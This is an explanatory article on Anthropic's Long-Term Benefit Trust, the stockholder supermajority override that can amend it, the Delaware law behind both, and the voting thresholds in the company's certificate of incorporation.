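# The stockholder supermajority override of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

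## What are the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stockholder override?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic set it up in 2023 because it expected its directors to face decisions about powerful AI with consequences far outside the company, and it wanted people who don't gain from its profits to choose most of the board.

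Anthropic also created a stockholder override, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders (well over half of the votes) amend the agreement that defines the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics argue that it lets investors revoke a trust that should limit their influence. Anthropic has described it as a failsafe for an untried structure.

### The public benefit corporation

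Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law whose directors must weigh more than stockholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering shares to the public, lists three things the company must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared copies of the charter and found that the earliest, from 2021, had a different goal, the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

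In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic explained why it thought this legal form was insufficient. Its argument starts with externalities, the harms and benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over how it affects them, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks and economic disruption to large gains in health, and it thought that law and social norms had not yet adapted to the technology.

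A public benefit corporation's legal form lets directors consider such effects, but it gives the public no power over them. Stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock as well. A director who gave profit too much weight would therefore answer only to people who benefit from profit. Anthropic wanted someone other than stockholders to choose some of its directors.

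Anthropic said that public benefit and commercial success seldom conflict in daily decisions. It expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events and long-range issues rather than run the business. One example it gave was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when a competitor might reach the market first.

### The trustees

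*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest early description of the trust's legal design. The three helped draft the trust and wrote as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they knew the unpublished documents at first hand but were also explaining a client's arrangement. The trust is a "purpose trust". In most trusts, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set up the trust. The trustees of a purpose trust pursue a stated goal instead. Here the goal mirrors Anthropic's own, which is to combine the pursuit of profit with the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects.

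The Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue negligent trustees, so someone else needs the right to sue. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, but they do not specify the amount or the period.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year:

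- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, which is tied to the effective altruism movement

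Shah was still the chair in October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office elect their successors. Morley and colleagues compared this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors replace themselves. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before making an appointment, although the lawyers described this as a duty to consider their views, not a veto. A sixth trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has only administrative duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

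### Class T stock and the board

The trust's power over the board comes from a special class of shares called Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. Anthropic amended its charter to create this stock when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, but not vote on other stockholder matters. It has no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing if the company's value rises.

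The trust's number of board seats grew in stages. It began with one of five, and Anthropic planned for it to rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. One milestone was a finding by the board that the company had raised $6 billion in total, according to charter text reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, regardless of fundraising. The company said it delayed this because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and because it thought young companies work best with few parties to consult.

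By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and four of them belonged to the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists who held each seat. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, filled three of the trust's seats. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, and loops assigned him to the trust by elimination. The trust's fourth seat was vacant on 7 October because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not yet replaced him. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the class that investors receive in private funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi. With one seat empty, the board could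 split three to three, and the chief executive would then have the deciding vote.

The trust still had four of the seven board seats when the company's shares began trading in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but one of the four appears to come with a condition. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. HeadTopics republishes other outlets' news, so its account is weaker evidence than the filing, but it fits the cover of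 the registration statement, where Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors. If this account is right, the trust controls three seats alone and needs the agreement of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei to reach a majority.

Along with the seats, the trust has two lesser rights. Anthropic must notify it in advance of certain major actions, which according to loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees may also request information and resources, though Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

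The trust does not manage Anthropic's daily operations and cannot dismiss the chief executive. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* quoted a company spokesperson in late 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's board had removed its own chief executive, Sam Altman. The spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had appointed a majority of directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the 2026 prospectus left this unchanged.

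The trust could influence a change of leadership indirectly. A company's board selects and oversees its chief executive, so directors elected by the trust could vote to replace that person. They would be using their own judgement, under duties to stockholders as well as to the public benefit, and trustees who disagreed could replace the directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine events like those at OpenAI happening at Anthropic.

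### The three governing documents

Three documents set the rules, and for most of the trust's existence outsiders could read only one of them.

The trust agreement is the contract that creates the trust and sets the trustees' powers and the ways to change them. Anthropic and its lawyers described parts of it in 2023 but did not publish the text. It was still not public on 7 October 2026, when loops called on the company to release it.

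Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its charter, defines each class of stock and its voting rights, including the right of Class T stockholders to elect directors. Delaware keeps the certificate on file and supplies copies on request. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the conduct of AI companies, obtained the certificate and its earlier versions from the state and posted them online. The copies Willison found in February 2026 dated from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026 to prepare for its public offering.

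The voting agreement is a separate contract about how its parties vote their shares. It was also unpublished in early October 2026. The certificate refers to the trust entering into this agreement, so loops concluded that the trust is a party. Without the text, readers can only guess what the trust promised, but loops raised the possibility that the agreement obliges it to choose directors in a particular way.

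This uneven access shaped the early debate. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counted only three public sources on the trust. Two of them, Anthropic's own account and the article by Morley and colleagues, did not give the size of the supermajority that could overrule the trustees. The public registration statement of October 2026 added sections on the company's governance structure and on the risks that structure poses to investors.

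### The override in plain terms

Most changes to the trust need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the stockholders. Under the override, stockholders with a large enough share of the votes can change the trust agreement even if every trustee objects. They can change the trust's powers as well as its procedures. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its "failsafe" provisions allow changes to "the Trust and its powers" without the trustees' consent. The required share of votes rises as the trust gains board seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience and expected the stakes to grow.

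Suppose a company has 100 voting shares with one vote each, and an amendment needs a supermajority of 75% of all the votes. Holders of 75 shares can pass it even if everyone else objects. Holders of 26 shares can stop it, because only 74 votes remain. If the requirement rises to 85%, supporters need 85 shares, and 16 are enough to stop them. A holding just large enough to stop an amendment is called a blocking minority. Now suppose the company issues another 100 shares that carry no vote. Only voting shares count toward the requirement, so 75 votes still meet the 75% threshold, although they now represent only 37.5% of all the shares. How hard an override would be therefore depends on which shares count and who owns them, as well as on the percentage required.

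The override's existence is well established, since both Anthropic and the lawyers who drafted it described it. Its exact reach was less clear to outsiders. In the September 2026 certificate, loops found no provision that let stockholders overrule the trust. The certificate did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent. loops therefore concluded that the override was in the trust agreement, and presumed that a large majority of stockholders could use it to dissolve the trust. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions changes to the trust but not dissolution.

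### Events from 2023 to November 2026

- May 2023: Anthropic closed its Series C round and created Class T stock.
- Late 2023: the trust had the right to elect one of five directors.
- June 2026: the company submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC, as Anthropic (2026) announced on the first of the month.
- September 2026: Anthropic amended its certificate and merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into a single share with the same function.
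- 26 October 2026: Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly. It set out five classes of stock, including a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general vote.
- 18 November 2026: the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share.
- 19 November 2026: the public shares, known as Class A stock, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT.
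- 20 November 2026: the offering closed. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion, of which selling stockholders received about $2 billion. It also sold about $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

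## How can the trust's rules be changed without the trustees' consent?

In October 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make amendments that "could materially alter the Trust or its rights". Only one of them works without the trustees' consent.

| Who must agree | When the route is available |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | No time limit stated |
| The trustees and the directors | Until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board |
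| A supermajority of stockholders alone | No time limit stated, but the required supermajority grows over time |

### The three amendment routes

The lawyers did not say how many stockholders must approve an amendment that the trustees also support. The number is presumably lower than the supermajority required without the trustees, since otherwise the trustees' agreement would make an amendment no easier.

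Anthropic did not mention the time limit on the route through the board in its own account. The lawyers gave no reason for the limit, but it is probably meant to stop the trust from expanding its powers without asking any stockholder. Once the trustees choose most of the directors, any deal they make with the board is largely a deal with their own appointees.

That route had probably closed by April 2026. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes an April 14 announcement in which Anthropic said the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. If the 2023 terms still applied, every later amendment of this kind needed stockholders' votes, whether or not the trustees consented.

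The same process covers the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the structure to withstand "end runs". A shared process helps because people who wanted to weaken the trust would otherwise start with whichever document was easiest to amend.

Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that interprets the override as a power to terminate the arrangement as well as amend it, which is broader than the power described in the 2023 accounts. A broad power to amend could have almost the same effect as termination, because stockholders could keep the trust in existence but remove all its functions.

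The group that can use the override had also changed by the time of the public offering. thezvi read the October 2026 registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. The 2023 routes are therefore the original design, and different people may have to agree today.

### The right to enforce the trust

Stockholders have a separate right to enforce the trust, which some early readers suspected was a second way to overrule the trustees. The right exists because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees. Courts in the English tradition generally refused to uphold non-charitable purpose trusts because nobody could ask a court to enforce them.

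Delaware changed this by statute. Section 3556 of title 12 of its code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, makes a trust for a stated purpose valid without a beneficiary if the purpose can be achieved. The trust agreement can name someone, called an "enforcer", to enforce the trust. If it names nobody, or the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company and trust disputes, appoints one. An older version of the section, in Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), has the same basic rule, so the rule was already law when Anthropic created its trust.

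Anthropic's trust agreement gives the company and qualifying groups of stockholders the right to sue the trustees. The stockholders must have held their shares for a minimum period. This requirement may be meant to deter investors from buying shares just to sue, although Morley and colleagues did not explain it.

Enforcing the trust means asking a court to apply the trust's existing rules. For example, if the agreement forbade trustees to take money from a competitor and one of them did, an enforcer could sue that trustee. An enforcer who merely disliked the trustees' choice of directors would have no grounds to sue, because the trustees would have broken no rule. An amendment could change the rules themselves, for instance by letting stockholders choose the trustees.

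The trust's broad purpose, to balance profit with the company's mission, makes this distinction less secure. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model, a group of stockholders could argue that the trustees had neglected profit. A court might well reject the claim, because a duty to balance leaves trustees a lot of discretion, but the threat of a lawsuit could still make them more cautious.

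Stockholders' ability to pursue such a claim depends partly on whether they would sue as fiduciaries, who must use their power for the trust's purpose rather than their own gain. An investor with fiduciary duties could not properly sue just to protect the value of its shares. Section 3556 treats enforcers as fiduciaries unless the trust agreement provides otherwise. Delaware recognised both fiduciary and non-fiduciary enforcers in a law that its governor signed in August 2025, according to the summary in Plural Policy's *An Act To Amend Title 12 And Title 13* (2025). Morley and colleagues did not say whether Anthropic's agreement keeps or removes enforcers' fiduciary duties.

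They also left open whether anyone else can enforce the trust. The statute allows a trust agreement to give its enforcers the exclusive right to sue. Even without such a clause, anyone asking a court to appoint or remove an enforcer normally needs a greater interest in the trust's purpose than the general public has. A member of the public who thought the trustees were too lenient with Anthropic would therefore have little chance of getting them into court, even though the trust's purpose refers to the benefit of humanity.

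The company has its own right to enforce, but a company's board normally controls its lawsuits, so directors whom the trustees elected would have to decide whether to sue the trustees. Stockholder groups are more independent of the trust but have more to gain financially.

Section 3556 refers to a separate procedure for modifying a trust by written consent. Unless the trust agreement provides otherwise, every serving enforcer must consent to such a modification or confirm in writing that they do not object. If a qualifying stockholder group counts as a serving enforcer, it might be able to block a change made this way. The rule may not affect the three routes that Morley and colleagues described, because those come from the agreement's own terms.

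A court could also change the trust. Under the Delaware Code (2023), the Court of Chancery can in some circumstances modify or terminate a purpose trust, but it must apply the trust's property in a way that fits the original purposes. A trust agreement can exclude or limit this power. Stockholders can use the override without going to court, and neither 2023 account mentions any requirement that they keep to the trust's original purpose.

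### Delaware's rules for changing the certificate

The trust agreement's own terms can set out how to amend it. The certificate has to follow a procedure in section 242 of Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. For an amendment that affects the rights of a class of stock, the usual steps are:

1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The board calls a special meeting of stockholders or puts the amendment on the agenda of the next annual meeting.
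3. Holders of a majority of all the outstanding stock entitled to vote approve the amendment. If it would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of one class, holders of a majority of that class must approve it too.
4. The company files the amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State.

If a certificate requires more than a majority vote, section 242 lets stockholders remove that requirement only by the same higher vote. Without this rule, a bare majority could lower the threshold and then pass the change it wanted.

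The separate class vote matters most for the trust. Class T stock has no general vote, but section 242 gives its holders a vote on amendments that would harm the class, even if the certificate doesn't. Because the trust holds all the Class T stock, the trustees could block an amendment that would take away the trust's right to elect directors.

Delaware's courts have read this protection narrowly. In January 2024 the state's Supreme Court decided a dispute over certificate amendments at Fox and Snap, in an opinion by Chief Justice Seitz (2024). According to the law firm Morris James, the court held that the right to sue is not a "power" of a class of stock, so an amendment that affected it did not need separate approval from each class. Simmerman, who had helped draft Anthropic's trust, was one of Fox's lawyers.

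The right to elect most of Anthropic's board has a much stronger claim to protection, because it belongs specifically to Class T stock. Indirect changes are harder to judge. Suppose an amendment left the trust with four directors but added four more seats for other stockholders to fill. The trust would keep its seats but lose its majority, and lawyers could disagree about whether the amendment had changed the powers of Class T stock.

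Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a supermajority can amend the certificate, among other documents, without the trustees' consent. That description is also hard to reconcile with Section 242, which gives the trust a class vote on any amendment that harms Class T stock.

The drafters could have dealt with this in at least two ways. They could have had the trust promise, in the trust agreement or another contract, to vote its Class T stock for any amendment the supermajority approves. Or they could have written a mechanism into the certificate from the start that lets a supermajority vote change the rights of Class T stock without a new amendment. The September 2026 certificate has no such mechanism, as loops found. A promise by the trust would fit that finding better, but this is an inference from the certificate and the statute.

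### An override through the trust agreement

Suppose the trust has elected four of Anthropic's seven directors, and those four refuse to release a new model because they think it is unsafe. Stockholders with enough votes for an override disagree and want to replace the trustees by amending the trust agreement.

The stockholders first have to put the amendment to a vote. Section 242 does not require a board resolution here, because the stockholders are not amending the certificate. The 2023 accounts do not specify who may call the vote or whether it requires a meeting. If stockholders can sign a written approval instead, the board has no obvious way to stop them. If they need a meeting that only the board can call, the four directors could refuse.

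The rules for changing the trust without the trustees' consent should be in the trust agreement and the company's bylaws. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exhibits Anthropic filed with its public registration statement, which include agreements on the trust and the founders and five charter and bylaw documents.

The company keeps the records of who owns its stock, so the stockholders would probably need its cooperation to count the votes, even if they could start the process themselves. The board might dispute which shares count towards the supermajority or whether a particular holder had validly approved the change. Neither 2023 account explains who settles such a dispute. The stockholders might have to ask a court to confirm the result, which would at least give the trustees time.

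If the amendment passes, it could remove the trustees, change how they choose their successors or require them to follow stockholders' instructions. The old trustees might refuse to leave. A qualifying group of stockholders could then use its right to enforce the trust, which does not include the power to amend it, and ask the Court of Chancery to apply the amended agreement.

The new trustees could then use the Class T stock to remove the directors who had blocked the model and elect others. They might need the nominating committee's consent to replace the fourth director, if HeadTopics described that seat correctly. Without that consent, the three new directors could still outvote the fourth if the three directors elected by other stockholders sided with them.

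The stockholders would not have amended the certificate. On paper, the trust would still elect a majority of the board and Class T stock would have the same rights as before, but different people would be using those rights.

### An override through the certificate

If the stockholders wanted a more permanent change, such as cutting the trust's board seats from four to one, they would have to amend the certificate, which sets the number of directors that Class T stock elects.

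Section 242 requires a board resolution before the stockholders can vote on an amendment, and the trust chose four of the seven directors. If those four vote against the resolution, the amendment fails, even if every other stockholder supports it.

The trustees would probably know about the plan before the board voted, since their right to advance notice seems likely to cover a proposal to take away most of their seats. They could use the time to persuade their directors or replace any who seemed ready to support the resolution.

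The four directors might not take the trust's side if they agreed that the trustees had acted badly. The board could then adopt the resolution and send the amendment to a vote. The trust would have its separate class vote, unless it had promised in advance to follow the supermajority.

The board might still be able to stop the amendment after the stockholders approve it. Under Section 242, the original resolution can reserve the board's right to abandon the amendment at any time before the filing takes effect. If it does, the trustees could replace some of their directors after losing the vote, and the new board could drop the amendment.

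These obstacles would be much smaller if the stockholders amended the trust agreement first. New trustees could elect directors willing to adopt the resolution, and then cast the Class T vote in favour of the amendment. Section 242 protects whoever controls the Class T stock at the time, so it would not protect the original trustees once an override had replaced them.

The board's power to prevent an override therefore depends largely on whether it can block the first vote, which is on the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues described the override as a failsafe against the trustees' own actions, and it would be a poor failsafe if directors whom the trustees had chosen could refuse to hold the vote. This suggests that the vote can be held without the board's cooperation, but the 2023 accounts do not describe how this would happen.

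According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class T stock still had its own conditions for amendment in the final prospectus of November 2026. If stockholders ended the trust, Section 3556 would send its remaining property, including its single Class T share, wherever the trust's terms direct, or follow a default rule if the terms are silent. The Standard reported that even if the share went to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the company's rules would require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

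## What thresholds did Anthropic's certificate of incorporation set?

Anthropic and its lawyers said in 2023 that the override needed a supermajority, but neither gave a figure. Zach Stein-Perlman thought nobody could assess the override without knowing how many votes it required and, ideally, who held them. On 11 June 2024 he obtained the certificate of incorporation and its past versions from Delaware, and the next day he published his findings in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

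The most important finding was the definition of the "Transfer Approval Threshold", the set of stockholder votes needed to change the certificate's provisions on Class T stock. Stein-Perlman quoted the definition in full. He warned that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole and wanted someone with expertise in corporate law to read the certificate too, so his quotations are stronger evidence than his interpretation.

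### The Transfer Approval Threshold

Stockholders can meet the threshold by winning either separate votes in three groups of stock or a single vote of all the voting stock together. Under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the requirements change on the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date.

| Way to meet the threshold | Stock that counts | Before the anniversary | From the anniversary on |
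|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes (all three needed) | Voting common stock held by the founders | A majority | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| | All other voting preferred stock | A majority of the voting power | At least 75% of the voting power |
| One combined vote | All stock with a general vote | At least 75% of the voting power | At least 85% of the voting power |

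Series A is the preferred stock from one early funding round. The certificate relies on the unpublished voting agreement to define who counts as a founder.

The definition excludes non-voting preferred stock from both methods. It also excludes any voting power of the Class T stock from the combined vote, so the trustees cannot use that stock to help or block reaching the 75% or 85% threshold.

Voting common stock held by anyone other than a founder counts in the combined vote but not in any of the three separate votes.

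Most of the requirements rise on the anniversary, but the share of Series A stock that supporters need falls slightly, from more than half to at least half.

### When the higher threshold began

Second-hand summaries disagree on whether the higher threshold began in November 2024 or November 2025. The certificate's wording supports November 2025.

According to the clause reproduced in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Final Phase-In Date is the earlier of 24 May 2027, four years after Anthropic created Class T stock, and eight months after the board finds that the company has raised $6 billion. Stein-Perlman's post and a later reply in the comments both put the Final Phase-In Date in November 2024, so the board must have made its finding in about March 2024. This fits the funding figures in the comments, which include $2.75 billion that Amazon added to its investment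 that month.

The trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors in November 2024, but the definition keeps the lower threshold in force for another year, so the higher threshold began in November 2025. Summaries that give November 2024 probably use the Final Phase-In Date by mistake instead of its anniversary.

During that extra year, the trust had its full rights over the board, but stockholders needed fewer votes to change those rights. Stein-Perlman said the threshold was "pretty low" until November 2025. However, the trust was not yet using all of its rights. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board until April 2026, and by then the higher threshold applied.

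### Meeting the threshold with half the votes

The threshold is easier to meet than the common shorthand "75%, later 85%" suggests, because the three separate votes can succeed with far fewer votes in total.

Suppose Anthropic had 100 votes, divided as in the table below. The numbers are invented, and the next section covers the company's real investors.

| Group | Votes held | Needed before the anniversary | Needed from the anniversary on |
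|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' common stock | 20 | 11 | 15 |
| Series A preferred stock | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Other voting preferred stock | 40 | 21 | 30 |
| Other common stock | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 50 |

Before the anniversary, holders of 38 votes could meet the threshold even if holders of the other 62 objected. From the anniversary on, they would need 50, still far below 85. The change could pass even if all the employees and other holders of common stock opposed it.

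The same holds for any division of the votes. If the founders have F votes, Series A holders have A and other voting preferred holders have P, the smallest number that can succeed under the later rules is:

0.75F + 0.5A + 0.75P

F, A and P together can't exceed the total number of votes, so this figure can't exceed 75% of the total. It is lower whenever Series A stock or other common stock has any votes. The separate votes therefore always require fewer votes in total than the 85% needed for the combined vote, provided the right people cast them.

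The combined vote matters when one of the three groups refuses to approve a change. Suppose the founders in the example oppose a change that everyone else supports. The separate votes fail because the founders' group has not approved, but the supporters still have 80 votes. That was enough before the anniversary, when the combined vote required 75, but not after it, when the requirement rose to 85.

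In this example, the higher threshold gave the founders a new veto. In general, founders who vote together could block both methods with more than 25% of all the votes before the anniversary, and with a little over 15% from the anniversary on. Under these rules, the founders' agreement could matter most, although critics usually describe the override as a power of outside investors.

The total number of votes can also change. Suppose opponents hold 20 of 100 votes, enough to block a change that needs 85% of the combined vote. If Anthropic issues 40 new voting shares to supporters of the change, the opponents hold 20 of 140 votes, or about 14%, and can no longer block it.

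From July 2024, the certificate required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total votes. The 40 new shares in the example carry about 29% of the votes, so they would not trigger this rule. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, although he said he didn't know how much such a low threshold would burden the company.

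Under the September 2026 certificate, as loops describes it, a simple majority of the board can issue stock that the certificate has already authorised. If the trust's directors hold a majority and vote together, they can refuse to issue it, but they have no similar control over sales by existing stockholders.

### The board's separate vote

In the version of the certificate that Stein-Perlman read, stockholders who met the Transfer Approval Threshold still needed the approval of at least 75% of the board to change the Class T provisions. This is stricter than Delaware's general rule, which requires only an ordinary board resolution.

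The 75% requirement means four directors on a board of five and six on a board of seven. In both cases any two directors could block an amendment, so the trust would not need all its directors to side with it. Stein-Perlman concluded that the requirement would give the trust "tons of protection" from amendments to the certificate once it had elected three of the five directors. He did not think this protection extended to changes in the trust agreement.

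The rule could also slow stockholders who had already used the override to replace the trustees. The new trustees could fill the trust's four seats on the seven-member board with people who supported the amendment, but it would still need the support of two of the three directors elected by other stockholders. HeadTopics reported that, under the 2026 structure, the trust needs the nominating committee's consent for its fourth director. If so, the new trustees would have even less control over the result.

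At first Stein-Perlman thought he had found a way around these rules. Amending the article on Class T stock, or the amendment rule itself, requires the Transfer Approval Threshold and 75% of the board. But a different article sets the composition of the board, so someone might try to reduce the trust's influence by rewriting that article instead.

He later decided that a provision in the Class T article prevents this. As he read it, Anthropic can't take away the Class T stockholder's powers as long as the stock exists. The article also appeared to let the stock exist forever unless the trust chose to convert it into ordinary shares.

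Stein-Perlman called this reading "crazy" because it protects the trust so strongly, and he suspected that he had misunderstood. If nobody can weaken the trust while Class T stock exists, and only the trust can end that stock, it is hard to see why the certificate also sets out the votes needed to amend the Class T article. Those votes may be able to remove the protection itself. Or the trust may have to agree to any amendment that harms it, in addition to the stockholders and the board, which would fit Delaware's rule that a class of stock gets its own vote on amendments that harm its rights. Stein-Perlman left the question open.

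### Do these thresholds apply to the override?

The override lets stockholders act without the trustees' consent. The certificate's rules don't seem to allow that, because they also require the approval of a board on which the trust can elect a majority. Stein-Perlman read the Transfer Approval Threshold as the vote needed to change the trust's arrangements in the certificate. He wrote that Anthropic's 2023 description of the override was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules, and suggested that Anthropic might also have been describing the trust agreement.

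loops, who read the September 2026 certificate, was firmer that the override must be in the trust agreement. The certificate's only mechanism for converting Class T stock requires a supermajority of several classes of stock as well as the trust's consent, and stockholders who need the trust's permission are not overriding it.

This inference is persuasive about where the override is. It doesn't settle how many votes the override requires, because the trust agreement could use the same thresholds as the certificate.

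The best evidence that the trust agreement sets the same threshold as the certificate comes from the lawyers who helped draft both documents. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate and the key agreements between the trust and the company use a "single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments that could materially alter the trust. If that is literally true, a vote that meets the Transfer Approval Threshold should also be enough to amend the trust agreement. The drafters had a practical reason to match the thresholds, because if the trust agreement required fewer votes, stockholders could replace the trustees under the easier rule and then use the new trustees' powers.

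The increase in the thresholds gives some support to the same view. The lawyers said the required supermajority would grow over time, and the certificate raises the threshold from 75% to 85% in the combined vote and from a majority to 75% in two of the three separate votes.

Anthropic's statement that the required supermajorities would increase as the trust's power phased in fits the certificate less well. The certificate's threshold stayed the same while the trust's entitlement grew from one director to three, and did not rise until a year after the trust reached three. Anthropic may have been simplifying, or the trust agreement may have a different schedule.

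Before November 2025, the separate votes required only a majority in each group, so "supermajority" describes them poorly too. In the example above, 38% of all the votes were enough, which an outsider who read Anthropic's 2023 account would hardly have expected.

The most serious difference between the two accounts is in the procedures. The lawyers described three routes, one of which requires only the stockholders' approval, while Stein-Perlman found one rule, which requires approval from the stockholders and three quarters of the board. The provision he couldn't reconcile with the amendment rule may explain part of this difference.

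The trust agreement most likely contains the override and uses the certificate's voting thresholds, or similar ones, but does not require board approval. This would explain both the lawyers' account and what loops found. It is still an inference, and the 75% and 85% figures are certain only for the certificate's own rules.

If the trust agreement includes the separate votes as well as the combined vote, the founders and two groups of investors could have used the override with about half of all the votes, or fewer. If it includes only the combined vote, stockholders have needed 85% since November 2025, and a fairly small minority could protect the trustees by blocking the override.

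### The certificate's versions up to September 2026

Anthropic amended the certificate several times, so people may have disagreed partly because they read different versions. Judging by the known versions, this is probably not the main cause.

The 2021 certificate came before the trust, so it can't help to interpret the override.

The text Stein-Perlman published in June 2024 best supports the view that the thresholds govern changes to the trust, because the amendment rule uses them for that purpose. But he also read the text as letting Class T stock last until the trust decides to convert it. More than two years later, loops drew a very similar conclusion from the same numbered provision. The requirement that the trust consent to a conversion therefore predates the September 2026 amendment.

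The March 2025 version kept the higher thresholds due to take effect that November, which were 75%, 50% and 75% in the separate votes and 85% in the combined vote. It supports the date worked out above, but it doesn't connect the thresholds to the trust agreement any more directly than the 2024 text does.

The certificate also limited the directors chosen by the trust. Certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, could require approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors then serving. On a five-member board, the trust's three directors would make up only 60%, so this requirement could stop them from acting alone, though it did not let stockholders overrule the trustees.

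loops found that this clause was gone from the certificate by September 2026, although the investors' agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers. With seven directors, the trust's four would have made up about 57%, which is also below 61%. The change therefore removed a possible limit on the trust's majority from the certificate itself.

The September version best supports loops's view of where the override is, because loops found no way in it for other stockholders to overrule the trust. The merger of 1,000 Class T shares into one doesn't affect this, since the trust still holds the whole class.

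loops did not give the percentages in the September version or mention the rule about 75% of the board. The certificate still used the term "Founders", which the voting agreement defines, and the conversion mechanism still required votes from more than one class. Both details suggest that the Transfer Approval Threshold survived in some form, but they don't show that its numbers stayed the same.

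loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the public offering. The registration statement that Anthropic filed later that October described a different set of share classes, including the founders' single share, so the votes counted under the earlier definition are a poor guide to who can override the trust in the public company.

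## Could Amazon, Google and other large investors have reached a supermajority?

Before the public offering, Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest outside investors, and critics worried that the two companies could supply much of the supermajority needed for an override. Time raised this possibility in May 2024, after Anthropic had taken in $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

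Amazon and Google almost certainly could not have contributed to a supermajority, because their shares carried no votes. Investors with voting shares could have contributed, but if the override uses the thresholds in the certificate, they probably needed the founders' support to reach a supermajority from November 2025 on.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares. He said they could not elect directors, and that their shares would not be counted in a vote to rewrite the trust's rules. Israel was speaking for the company, but a regulator's findings and court filings support his account.

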